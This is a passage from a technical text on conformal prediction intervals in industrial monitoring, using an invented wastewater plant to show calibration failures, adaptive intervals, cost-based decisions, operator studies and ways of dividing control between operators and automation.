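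A factory that makes semiconductor materials had a milder form of the problem. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) found that overall coverage nearly always exceeded its target but varied widely with the value measured. The 90% intervals extended past a control limit for only about 80% of the batches that ended up outside the limits. Some of this gap would remain even if coverage were right under all conditions, because batches outside the limits are more likely than others to land far from their predicted values. Operators therefore cannot expect 90% intervals to warn them of 90% of breaches.

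Averages over several forecast horizons can also hide poor calibration at the longer ones. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, the ensembles' own ranges contained too few of the true values for three of the simulated systems, and the shortfall grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

### Why no method can guarantee every condition

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives one of the proofs that, without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee coverage under every exact condition. If conditions vary continuously, so that no exact combination recurs, a method with this guarantee must give an infinitely wide interval at least 90 percent of the time.

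The records contain no other hour with exactly the same readings as the present one, so engineers normally assume that similar conditions lead to similar outcomes. Without that assumption, ammonium under the present conditions could be 3 mg/L or 30, and no finite interval is sure to contain the true value. The assumption is sensible on an ordinary day, but it can fail in an upset. If a solvent kills the bacteria, the flow and temperature may match yesterday's while the outcome is completely different.

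Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered a weaker guarantee, which allows poor coverage in very small groups of cases. It requires coverage of 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A simple way to achieve this is to raise the overall coverage to

1 − αδ.

An overall coverage target of 99.8% (1 − 0.1 × 0.02) is enough for 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of hours. At that level, the intervals miss at most 0.2% of all hours, so they would still cover 90% of a group with 2% of the hours even if every miss fell within it.

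Barber and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can give intervals much narrower on average than those from this simple solution. At the wastewater plant, the 99% interval for a forecast of 3.2 already ran from 1.3 to 5.1 mg/L. A 99.8% interval would need at least 499 held-back cases to be finite.

These results rule out a guarantee for every possible group, but not for a few groups that engineers define in advance.

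### Fouling, new feedstock and drifting sensors

Split conformal prediction assumes that new cases come from the same process as the held-back ones, but plants change. As the devices that release air into the wastewater tank clog, the same air supply delivers less oxygen, and ammonium rises above the forecast. Suppose this adds 0.5 mg/L to every reading, and the original errors were high as often as low. With the invented errors used earlier, an interval of ±0.8 mg/L would then cover about 73 percent of readings instead of 90 percent. One reading in four would be above the interval, up from one in twenty.

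A new feedstock, such as a different crude oil or the waste from a new factory, can lower coverage even if the model is no worse under any one condition. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that coverage falls when difficult cases become more common than they were in the held-back data. If upsets rose from 2 to 10 percent of hours in the opening example, overall coverage would fall from 90 to 84 percent.

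A drifting sensor is harder to detect because it also supplies the measurements that people use to check the prediction intervals. If the ammonium sensor drifts until it reads 1 mg/L too low, a model that keeps learning from it will forecast the false readings. Its intervals may contain 90 percent of those readings while the water exceeds the legal limit. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) makes the general point that a wrong but internally consistent model can still show its stated coverage.

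The plant needs an independent measurement, such as a laboratory sample, to expose sensor drift. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) describes this drift as non-linear and unpredictable, and especially harmful when it is fast compared with the time between maintenance visits. It proposes checking the most uncertain sensors more often and the others less often, keeping the total number of checks the same.

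### Missing and correlated measurements

Engineers can calculate a forecast's error only if they have a measurement to compare it with. If the ammonium sensor tends to fail in storms, the held-back errors will include few from storms, and the intervals will be too narrow during storms.

At the Danish Avedøre plant, 43 percent of the values were missing, and the share missing depended on the phase of the treatment process. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* tested its simulator only on periods with complete measurements, which were 4.4 percent of the candidate periods, so the results may not apply to the others.

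The researchers also hid recent readings in 64 of these complete periods, and the error in each forecast quantity rose by less than 10 percent. This suggests that the simulator can tolerate a short sensor failure. But they chose the periods at random, whereas a real sensor may fail for the same reason the plant has become hard to predict.

Misses also come in runs, because the errors of neighbouring hours are related. Suppose 10 percent of hours are misses, and each miss has a 70 percent chance of being followed by another. The average run then lasts 3.3 hours. The chance that any given three consecutive hours are all misses is 4.9 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if misses were independent. Coverage is 90 percent in both cases, but when misses cluster, the operator may lose a whole morning of usable forecasts.

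Correlation also matters when an operator needs several predictions to be right at once. Bùi's *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems* used data from a test rig in which a cooler, valve, pump and accumulator could each be in one of several states of wear. For each component, the software gave a set of possible states with 95 percent coverage. All four sets contained the true state in only about 82 percent of the rig's one-minute cycles, and in every cycle of only about half the ten-cycle blocks.

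Bùi then calibrated on the worst error in each block of ten cycles. Coverage of whole blocks rose to 97 percent with one model and 95 percent with the other, but the answers became vague. Of 144 possible combinations of states, the first model left an average of 104 open and the second left 14. The second model's block coverage fell to 83 percent on cycles in which the rig had not yet settled. Bùi is the sole author of the preprint and used an AI tool to help write the analysis code, so somebody else should repeat the work.

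### When the operator acts on the forecast

An operator who adds air because of a forecast changes the outcome that the model was forecasting. The forecast therefore has to state the plan it assumes, for example "4.3 mg/L at 13:00 if the air supply stays the same". A second forecast can then show the result of adding air now. In mathematical terms, the model estimates

P(future readings | past readings, planned settings, expected inflow).

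*Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) describes the same approach for nuclear reactors, in which a model predicts the reactor's future state under each possible control strategy.

Preventing breaches also distorts later scoring of the software's warnings. Suppose the software warns of a breach 100 times, and 80 of those breaches would have happened if the operator had done nothing. The operator adds air every time, and only 5 breaches occur. Anyone who ignores the operator's actions will count 95 false alarms instead of 20.

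Leaving out the hours in which the operator acted does not solve this, because most of the remaining hours had low forecasts or warnings that the operator did not believe. A better check is to rerun the model with the settings the operator used and compare that forecast with the reading. This tests the model only on actions that people took, so it cannot show whether a breach would have happened without those actions.

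A model trained on such records may also learn the wrong effect. If operators always add air when ammonium is likely to rise, more air will coincide with more ammonium in the records. In one test of the Avedøre simulator, raising the oxygen setpoint by 0.2 mg/L increased the predicted ammonium by 1.4 mg/L after 300 time steps, and lowering it by the same amount reduced the prediction by 1.1 mg/L. The predictions moved in the same directions in a second test period. More oxygen normally lowers ammonium, so an operator who relied on these predictions to lower it would cut the air when the bacteria needed more.

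The researchers suggest that the plant's alternating phases, with and without air, may explain the result. They also warn that the simulator learned associations from past operation, which do not prove cause and effect. Separating the two explanations would require deliberately varying the setpoint.

Calibration can also fail when software searches for the best setting, because the search tends to pick settings for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) tested a safety margin based on conformal prediction. Its coverage was close to target on randomly chosen inputs, but in 6 of 15 runs, the decisions the software chose with the margin broke a limit slightly more often than those it chose without one.

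### How far ahead the wastewater simulator was useful

The Avedøre researchers tested how long their simulator's forecasts stayed useful in 64 periods. A forecast counted as useful if it beat persistence, which holds the last known value constant, and kept its error within a set bound.

Ammonium, nitrate and dissolved oxygen passed for the full 1,000 time steps, or about 33 hours. Nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that the treatment process can release, and suspended solids did not pass. An operator could therefore use the simulator to forecast ammonium over the next day, but should not assume it predicts the same plan's emissions equally well.

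Persistence is an easy forecast to beat over 33 hours in a plant that changes phase every two or three hours. A forecast that repeated the previous day's pattern would have been a harder test. The simulator also received the future inflow and temperature, which an operator would have only as forecasts. The study covers one plant. It plots 95% ranges for two periods, but its five performance measures do not include coverage, which is how often such ranges contain the measurement. An operator would need to know this, especially in upsets.

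### What a record without misses can prove

If upsets are rare, even a perfect record proves little. Let p be the probability that the interval misses in an upset, and suppose that upsets are independent. The probability of n upsets without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

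p ≈ 3/n.

After 30 upsets without a miss, the true miss rate may still be as high as about 10 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 upsets without a miss, or a century at three upsets a year. A single miss in 30 upsets raises the limit to about 15 percent, according to a more general formula that Vovk also gives.

A storm that lasts 30 hours counts as one upset in this calculation, because its hourly errors are related. Utilities can pool records from several plants to get more cases, but only if the model fails in similar ways at each.

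*OperAItor* (2026) tested three ways of diagnosing faults in 20 simulated scenarios at a chemical plant. Each method's top three suggestions included a true fault in every scenario. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real faults, 20 successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14 percent. The simplest method put a true fault first in 14 scenarios, so an operator who checked only the top suggestion would have been misled in the other six.

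### Widening the interval after a miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the intervals as results arrive. The software keeps a working miss rate αₜ, which it uses to set the width, and updates it after each result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With a target of 10 percent, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.9γ, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.1γ. One miss therefore offsets nine hits, so αₜ has no net change when one interval in ten misses.

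Another difficulty at the wastewater plant is that each forecast's result arrives three hours after the forecast is made. Suppose an upset begins at 10:00 and makes every forecast 1.5 mg/L too low. The working rate starts at 0.10, and γ is 0.05. The software uses the same 99 invented errors as before, so the half-width is 0.8 mg/L at the 90% level, 1.1 at 95% and 1.9 at 99%.

| Time | Half-width of the interval for this reading (mg/L) | Result | New αₜ | Half-width for the forecast three hours ahead (mg/L) |
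|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0.8 | Miss | 0.055 | 1.1 |
| 11:00 | 0.8 | Miss | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| 12:00 | 0.8 | Miss | −0.035 | Infinite |
| 13:00 | 1.1 | Miss | −0.080 | Infinite |
| 14:00 | 1.9 | Hit | −0.075 | Infinite |

The first four intervals miss. The fifth is wide enough, but by then the software is giving infinite intervals for later hours. They stay infinite until 07:00 the next day, because each hit raises αₜ by only 0.005. These infinite intervals count as hits in the coverage figure, although they give the operator no information.

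A smaller step avoids the infinite intervals but reacts too slowly. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With that step, four misses would lower αₜ only from 0.10 to 0.082, and the interval would hardly change during the upset.

If each result arrives before the next forecast, the method guarantees that the average miss rate approaches the target, however the process changes. After T forecasts with a starting rate of 0.10, the two differ by at most

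(0.9 + γ)/(Tγ).

With γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, so it takes about 18,100 hourly forecasts, or two years, to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target. With γ = 0.05, it takes about 1,900 hours, or 79 days. These are worst-case figures, and the average may settle much sooner.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. It performed well on all of them, including some for which a fixed method failed badly, such as Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But they measured coverage over periods of about two years, so the method is well suited to gradual changes such as fouling. It cannot guarantee coverage during an upset of a few hours, and it cannot correct for a drifting sensor, because it counts hits and misses using that sensor's readings.

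### Separate intervals for each operating regime

The composting study calibrated separately for each operating regime. Vovk proved that this method guarantees average coverage within each category. *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026), a study of nuclear data, calls the method Mondrian conformal prediction.

The regime must be known when the software makes its forecast, as *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) specifies for the regimes its method monitors. A rain gauge can identify a storm in time, but a solvent spill may go unrecognised for hours, during which the software would use the interval for normal operation.

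Rare regimes also provide few errors for calibration. A finite 90 percent interval requires at least nine independent storms, and with exactly nine, its half-width is the largest of the nine errors. There is a 13 percent chance (0.8⁹) that all nine errors are small enough to leave long-run coverage below 80 percent, even though the guarantee holds on average.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can warn the operator when current readings look unfamiliar compared with past ones. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes how conformal prediction can flag unknown faults this way in a space launcher. In one of *OperAItor*'s tests, a pressure sensor developed a bias that disrupted its usual relationship with the other measurements. The monitor confirmed the fault within a minute.

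A warning that inputs have changed does not show how wrong the forecast will be. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1 percent in some tasks and by more than 70 percent in others. Standard detectors found a shift in all eight, but the strength of their signal was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage, so an operator could not have used it to decide which forecasts to stop using.

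Familiar inputs do not guarantee a good forecast either. In *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) point out that some unsafe plans closely resemble past operation, while a plan that looks new may be beneficial. Their software can therefore withhold approval from an action it cannot certify, even when the inputs look familiar. The inputs may also look normal until the damage appears if no instrument measures the substance that caused the upset.

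### Simulated upsets and the tests so far

A simulator can supply the upsets that a real plant lacks. *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation* (2026) describes the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use as a benchmark, with 21 predefined faults. Engineers could run 300 simulated upsets much sooner than a real plant would experience that many. If the intervals never missed, the 3/n rule would put the miss rate below about 1 percent for upsets like those in the simulator. Neither the rule nor the conformal guarantee accounts for differences between the simulator and the plant.

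Published coverage tests contain little evidence from real upsets. In March 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* reported no known use of conformal prediction to measure uncertainty in nuclear engineering. Studies have since appeared, but *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026) is about the swelling of reactor materials, and the *Multigroup Cross Sections* study is about data for reactor calculations. Neither tests forecasts during a plant fault.

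Results for fault diagnosis are more encouraging. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) presents a method that outputs a set of possible faults instead of a single answer. The sets contained the true fault at the stated rate, even for models that were often wrong about the single most likely fault. But sets can reach that rate by listing many faults, which leaves the operator to find the right one.

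*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) tested prediction intervals on hydrogen releases, a hazard for which an operator would need a quick forecast. The 95% intervals contained 99.0 percent of 14,694 sensor readings, so they were wider than necessary but erred toward caution. However, all the readings came from four experiments. If each experiment counts as one case, four successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 53 percent.

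## How people turn a stated uncertainty into a decision

An operator with a well-calibrated forecast still has to decide what to do. Suppose that at 10:00 the software at the invented wastewater plant forecasts 3.2 mg/L for 13:00, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 4.0. Whether the operator should add air depends on the forecast, the cost of the air and the cost of breaking the limit.

### When a precaution pays

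Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. Taking the precaution always costs C, while doing nothing costs pL on average. The precaution is therefore cheaper when pL > C, or

p > C/L.

At the wastewater plant, an hour of extra air costs 300 in the local currency and a breach costs 6,000. The threshold is 300/6,000, or 5 percent. If the 90% interval has equal tails, 5 percent of readings will be above 4.0 mg/L. The forecast probability of a breach then equals the threshold, so both choices cost 300 on average.

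The same forecast of 3.2 mg/L can lead to a different decision if the interval is narrower or wider.

| 90% interval (mg/L) | Chance of a reading above 4.0 | Average loss without extra air | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 ± 0.3 | Almost none | Almost none | Leave the air alone |
| 3.2 ± 0.8 | 5% | 300 | Either |
| 3.2 ± 1.6 | About 21% | About 1,230 | Add air |

These percentages assume that forecast errors are normally distributed, but the decisions require only that the actual value be as likely to fall above the interval as below it. The chance of a breach is then at most 5 percent if the upper end of the interval is below 4.0, and at least 5 percent if it is above 4.0.

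Knowing the interval widths saves money. Suppose the software forecasts 3.2 mg/L in 100 different hours, with the narrow interval in 60 of them, the middle one in 30 and the wide one in 10. Always adding air costs 30,000, and never adding it costs about 21,000 in breaches. An operator who can see the widths and follows the rule pays about 12,000. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the value of information as the saving it allows over the best fixed choice made without it. Here the best fixed choice is never adding air, so the widths are worth about 9,000.

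The rule assumes the precaution always works. If extra air prevented only 80 percent of breaches, the threshold would rise to 300/(0.8 × 6,000), or 6.25 percent. The rule also puts a price on a breach, which a regulator may not accept.

Conformal intervals do not guarantee equal tails. With the lopsided errors in the earlier example, the chance of a reading above 4.0 mg/L is about 7 percent, even though the two-sided interval still ends at 4.0. The average loss without extra air is 420, so the operator should add air. A one-sided 95 percent upper bound would be above 4.0 and lead to the right choice.

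A direct probability, such as "7 percent chance of exceeding 4.0", is more flexible than a 95% bound. If electricity became twice as expensive in the evening, the threshold for acting would rise to 10 percent, and the bound would no longer match the decision. The operator could still compare the 7 percent with the new threshold and see that the airflow should stay unchanged.

### Whether people follow the rule

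Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested decisions of this kind in three experiments published in 2012. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and had to either pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. All of them saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature. Some also saw an estimate of its uncertainty, advice on whether to salt, or both.

People who saw the uncertainty estimate salted more often when they should have and less often when it was unnecessary. They also trusted the forecast more. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice combined with the uncertainty estimate gave the best results. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only temperatures grew reluctant to salt, and the uncertainty estimate reduced this reluctance.

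In a further study in 2015, LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the advice to salt roads was a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly improve decisions, but adding a probability did. A plant may therefore gain more from stating the chance of a breach than from slightly reducing false alarms. However, the participants were students rather than road managers and could learn the result of each decision immediately.

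Intervals are easier to misread. When Sonia Savelli and Joslyn showed people the range of a temperature forecast as a graphic, a substantial minority took its ends for forecasts of the daytime high and the night-time low. Hullman and colleagues note that even researchers misinterpret 95% confidence intervals, and that some applied papers wrongly describe average conformal coverage as "personalized" to each case.

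An operator could also mistake an interval for the full range of possible outcomes. If an 80% interval ended at 4.0 mg/L, the operator would think a breach impossible and leave the airflow unchanged. If the tails are equal, however, the chance of a breach is 10%, and doing nothing costs 600 on average. The same mistake would do no harm with a 95% upper bound, because the rule already requires leaving the airflow unchanged whenever that bound is below 4.0 mg/L. Engineers can therefore protect against this mistake by choosing a bound that fits the costs.

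### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so the operator cannot tell a probable fault from a remote possibility. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed likelihood alarms, which have several levels that show how likely a fault is.

The detector described earlier gave 1,098 alarms in 100,000 hours, of which 99 were real. Suppose its designers could divide the alarms into two levels:

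| Alarm level | Alarms | Real faults | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| Amber | 938 | 19 | 2% |

Responding to a red alarm is worthwhile if the loss it prevents is more than twice the cost of responding. For an amber alarm, the loss has to be more than about 49 times the cost. An operator might therefore interrupt other work for a red alarm but only glance at a second instrument for an amber one.

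In 2014, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones in simulated control-room work. Participants handled alarms while doing another task, and some could check the underlying data before responding. With likelihood alarms, participants trusted the system more, responded to more alarms and did better at both tasks. Being able to check the data helped them handle either type of alarm. Checking made them worse at the other task with ordinary alarms but not with likelihood alarms, probably because with likelihood alarms they knew which ones were worth checking.

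The amber level also carries a risk. In the invented numbers, an operator who learned to ignore every amber alarm would miss 19 of the 99 faults.

### Trials of prediction sets

For a diagnosis, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a range of numbers. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such sets help people. In the main experiment, 450 paid participants each did one of three labelling tasks with either no help, a list of the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set that was longer when the model was less certain. The lists and sets contained the right answer about equally often.

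| Task | Answers to choose from | Average length of conformal set | Benefit over no help | Benefit over three-answer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object in a photograph | 20 | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Naming the emotion in a comment | 10 | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Classifying a name in a sentence | 10 | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The benefits in the table are gains in accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants. Values around 0.5 count as medium and 0.8 as large. In the emotion task, average accuracy was 59.1 percent with conformal sets and 55.4 percent with three-answer lists. All the gains were statistically significant, but conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

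Cresswell and colleagues then recruited another 150 people for follow-up tests. Longer sets with similar coverage lowered accuracy in the emotion task to 56.9 percent, mainly because fewer sets contained a single answer. People also tended to do worse with the sets than without them on some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as batteries and buckets.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, got less favourable results. Their 600 participants each labelled 16 images and could choose from a much longer list of labels. They saw no prediction, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. People with conformal sets were less accurate on ordinary images than people with the top answers, but the sets gave some advantage on images the researchers had degraded with blur, snow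 or frost.

Zhang and colleagues showed the model's confidence in each of its top answers, while Cresswell and colleagues deliberately withheld such figures. A conformal set may therefore be better than a bare list but worse than a list with reasonably accurate probabilities. The sets in the image trial could also be very long, with more than 100 possible labels for about 5 percent of the ordinary images from which the researchers drew their examples.

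Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez tested a stricter use of prediction sets with 2,751 participants. Those who had to choose an answer from the set were more accurate than those who could pick any of 16 labels. But this comparison does not show how well people would have done without any sets. In a plant, the restriction would prevent an operator from diagnosing a fault that the model had left out of the set, and such omissions are most likely in an unusual upset.

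None of these trials tested numerical intervals, time series or professional operators. The operator's task most like labelling an image is choosing among possible faults, but a diagnosis can take hours, and acting on a wrong one can change the plant. Participants in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues saw the correct answer after each choice, while an operator may never learn the correct diagnosis.

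The trials also measured accuracy, which is a poor measure of decisions when some mistakes do more harm than others. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who should test for a deadly cancer even when a harmless condition is more likely. At the wastewater plant, adding air is the right decision at a 7 percent risk of exceeding the limit, even though the reading would have stayed within the limit 93 percent of the time without it.

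### When the operator knows something the model does not

A calibrated probability is an average over cases that the model does not distinguish. An operator who has just heard that a factory will empty its tanks can tell those cases apart, so the displayed probability is no longer right for the current case. Hullman and colleagues point out that relying on the model can then lead to a worse decision than relying on one's own information.

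In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez assume that a sensible person becomes more willing to act as the model's confidence or their own rises. They prove that this can be a poor strategy even if the model is calibrated. It works only if the chance of the predicted event does not fall when both kinds of confidence rise, a condition they call human alignment.

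Suppose the wastewater software displays a breach risk of either 4 or 8 percent, and the operator is either calm or worried. The records contain 100 hours of each combination.

| Risk on the display | Breaches when the operator is calm | Breaches when the operator is worried |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 in 100 | 7 in 100 |
| 8% | 13 in 100 | 3 in 100 |

Breaches average 4 percent in the top row and 8 percent in the bottom row, so the software is calibrated. When only the operator is worried, the reason is usually something the sensors miss, such as a call from a factory. But when the display shows 8 percent and the operator is worried too, the displayed figure and the worry often come from the same faulty inflow sensor, and the real risk is low.

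With a threshold of 5 percent, the operator should add air in the hours with 7 or 13 breaches per 100, but not in the hours with 3. Over all 400 hours, this would cost 84,000 in air and breaches. But it requires a worried operator to add air when the display shows 4 percent and not when it shows 8 percent, which hardly anyone would do. The best strategy without this reversal is to add air in every hour except when the operator is calm and the display shows 4 percent. It costs 96,000.

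*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* found misalignment in three experimental sets of human judgements, about art, sarcasm and census data, which suggests that it is a practical problem. Participants' confidence rose with the model's, regardless of how confident they had been before seeing it.

Engineers could correct the displayed risk by calibrating it separately for calm and worried operators. Operators would have to record their opinion before seeing the forecast. Because breaches are so rare, 100 hours for each combination of displayed risk and operator opinion would be far too few for a reliable estimate.

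Hullman and colleagues also object that a prediction set does not show which of its members are most likely. A person who wants the lowest average cost therefore has no single best way to use the set, whereas the cost rule turns a calibrated probability directly into a decision.

A person who wants to limit the worst outcome can treat every member of the set as possible and choose the action with the smallest worst loss. At the wastewater plant, this means adding air whenever the interval extends above 4.0. But this strategy ignores how likely a breach is. If air cost 1,200 instead of 300, the operator should add it only when the risk of a breach exceeds 20%, yet the strategy would still require it for a 90% interval ending at 4.1. The researchers do not conclude that plants or hospitals should avoid sets, because people may not use probabilities ideally either.

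### Paper-mill operators and a 42 percent confidence

In *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) asked industrial operators how they would want a forecast's uncertainty displayed. The study is a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, written with the research arm of ABB, which sells industrial control systems. It followed a larger project in which operators found displays of uncertainty hard to interpret.

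The thesis concerns pulp bleaching at Holmen's Braviken paper mill in Sweden, where operators decide when to start making brighter pulp. Newly bleached pulp takes 3 to 14 hours to replace the old pulp in the storage towers, depending on how full they are. If the pulp comes out too bright, a little dye corrects it cheaply. If it is too dark, the mill cannot send it to customers and may have to stop production.

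The mill therefore deliberately starts bleaching early, which wastes chemicals. This follows the logic of the cost rule, but without a stated probability. The thesis doesn't give the costs needed to calculate a threshold. Still, a forecast with a known error could let operators start later when the risk is low.

The researchers interviewed six operators at Braviken for 20 to 30 minutes each and watched another at a different mill for half a day. They then tested their design ideas with ten designers, researchers and students, and built an interactive prototype that four Braviken operators tried.

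The prototype showed forecast brightness as a line with a blurred band around it. A separate gauge gave the model's confidence in the forecast as 42 percent. As the researchers intended, most of the four operators took this to mean the probability that the forecast would match the outcome. One considered a forecast with even 42 percent confidence more reliable than the current manual method. Another said that a confidence number "alone doesn't say much" without context.

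That complaint is justified, because brightness is measured on a continuous scale and a forecast hardly ever matches the outcome exactly. "42 percent" means little unless the display shows how close counts as a match. An operator deciding when to start bleaching needs to know the chance that the pulp will be bright enough by the required time. The operators wanted to know whether the forecast was within an acceptable range of the target.

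Most of them understood the blurred band as the margin within which the outcome might fall, but one did not understand the colours around the line. Another preferred to have both the graph and the percentage.

Experienced operators wanted explanations so they could check that the model considered the same factors they did. A less experienced operator wanted to see how the forecast changed with the raw material or the amount of pulp, which could also help beginners learn the process. One operator who tried the prototype worried more about the mill's poorly calibrated sensors than about the model. Explaining why confidence was low could help an operator with this concern decide whether to check an instrument or wait for more data.

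The interviewees disagreed at first about whether the system should show the model's past accuracy. One thought it would give a false sense of security because conditions always change. Another said that without it he would take the predictions "with a pinch of salt". All four who tried the prototype valued the feature, partly because the mill's present system makes it hard to look up past decisions and their results. Some also wanted a record they could use to justify their choices.

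This concern with justification may affect how operators weigh the consequences of a decision. An interviewee at Braviken said it felt safe not to be formally responsible for a decision. At the wastewater plant, an operator who gets the blame for a breach but never sees the electricity bill might add air even when the risk of a breach is only 1 percent. A better forecast would not change the difference between what the operator and the utility stand to lose.

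On a scale from −2 to 2, the four operators gave the prototype an average of 0.9 for usefulness and 1.0 for satisfaction. The combined score for understanding and trust was 0.67. One operator rated the prototype negatively throughout. With so few people, these averages are weak evidence of how operators in general would rate it.

Ljungberg and Kjellberg conclude that communicating uncertainty well encourages more reflective decisions and suitable reliance on AI, but their study measured neither. The prototype used invented data, nobody had to run a process with it, and the study did not compare it with a display that left out the uncertainty. Some participants said little when asked to think aloud, and several were confused by the idea of AI itself. The study is good evidence of what a few operators want and what confuses them, but it cannot show that they would make better decisions.

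### What to show the operator

The most useful figure for the wastewater operator is the chance of the event that matters, shown with the air supply it assumes and the threshold for acting. For example, the screen could display "If the air supply stays the same, there is a 7 in 100 chance of exceeding 4.0 mg/L at 13:00. Extra air is worth its cost when the chance is above 5 in 100." Joslyn and LeClerc's experiments support showing the risk and the advice together. Managers should set the threshold so that operators do not have to guess how much the utility is willing to spend.

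The "7 in 100" wording also has some support. Ljungberg and Kjellberg cite a study of skin cancer screening in which people adjusted their reliance on an AI better when they saw how often it had been right. Adding "93 in 100 chance of staying within the limit" could help counter framing, the tendency to react differently to the same risk depending on whether it is stated in positive or negative terms. The researchers had a guideline for this but dropped it because designers found it hard to turn into a display and no operator had asked for it.

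If the screen also has a graph, it should mark the 95% upper bound and the legal limit. A blurred band does not imply that readings cannot fall outside it, but it does not show the operator the level that 5% of readings are expected to exceed. A labelled line at the upper bound shows that level and can be combined with the blur.

Past accuracy should be calculated only from forecasts made under the same conditions as the present one, as Ljungberg and Kjellberg propose. In practice, this means sorting forecasts into a few broad groups, such as dry weather and storms. The display should show the number of cases in the group as well as the percentage.

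Operators also liked being able to change an input and see a new forecast. This would suit the wastewater decision, which depends on comparing the forecasts with and without extra air. But a model can get the direction of an effect wrong, as the Avedøre simulator may have done with oxygen, and the wrong forecast could look as convincing as a correct one. A utility should therefore first check the predicted effects at the plant.

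For hourly decisions, the software could ask the operator for a quick judgement of the risk before showing its own. Each answer would take only a few seconds, and over time the answers would provide the records needed to find misalignment. During a flood of alarms, the question would distract the operator, and a red alarm with one instrument to check would be more useful.

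## Dividing decisions between the operator and the AI

A display can show the chance of a breach and the threshold for acting, but managers must still decide who makes the change. At the invented wastewater plant, the operator could approve every change to the air supply, the software could make the changes itself, or each could be in charge at certain hours. The best choice depends largely on how often the operator corrects wrong recommendations and how often the operator makes right ones worse.

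### Four working arrangements

**The AI advises and the operator confirms.** The operator compares each recommendation with the other readings, then accepts or changes it. Operators typically fail by approving recommendations out of habit. If 95 percent of the hourly recommendations are right, five eight-hour shifts contain about two wrong ones. An operator who has approved thirty good recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

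**The AI acts unless the operator vetoes it in time.** The software announces a change and makes it ten minutes later. Suppose that in quiet hours the operator sees 70 percent of announcements in time and recognises 60 percent of the wrong changes among them. The veto then stops 42 percent of wrong changes. In a flood of alarms, the operator might see only 20 percent in time, and the veto would stop just 12 percent at the same recognition rate. The software is also more likely to be wrong in those hours.

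A veto or a stop button is also a crude tool. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes temporary interventions that let the automation resume. A user can pause it, reject one decision, take over detailed control for a while, or change a threshold for a limited time. At the wastewater plant, an operator could hold the air constant while a technician cleans the ammonium sensor. Herrmann adds that users must be able to see clearly when the automation has resumed. Otherwise an operator may keep waiting for the controller to act while it is still paused.

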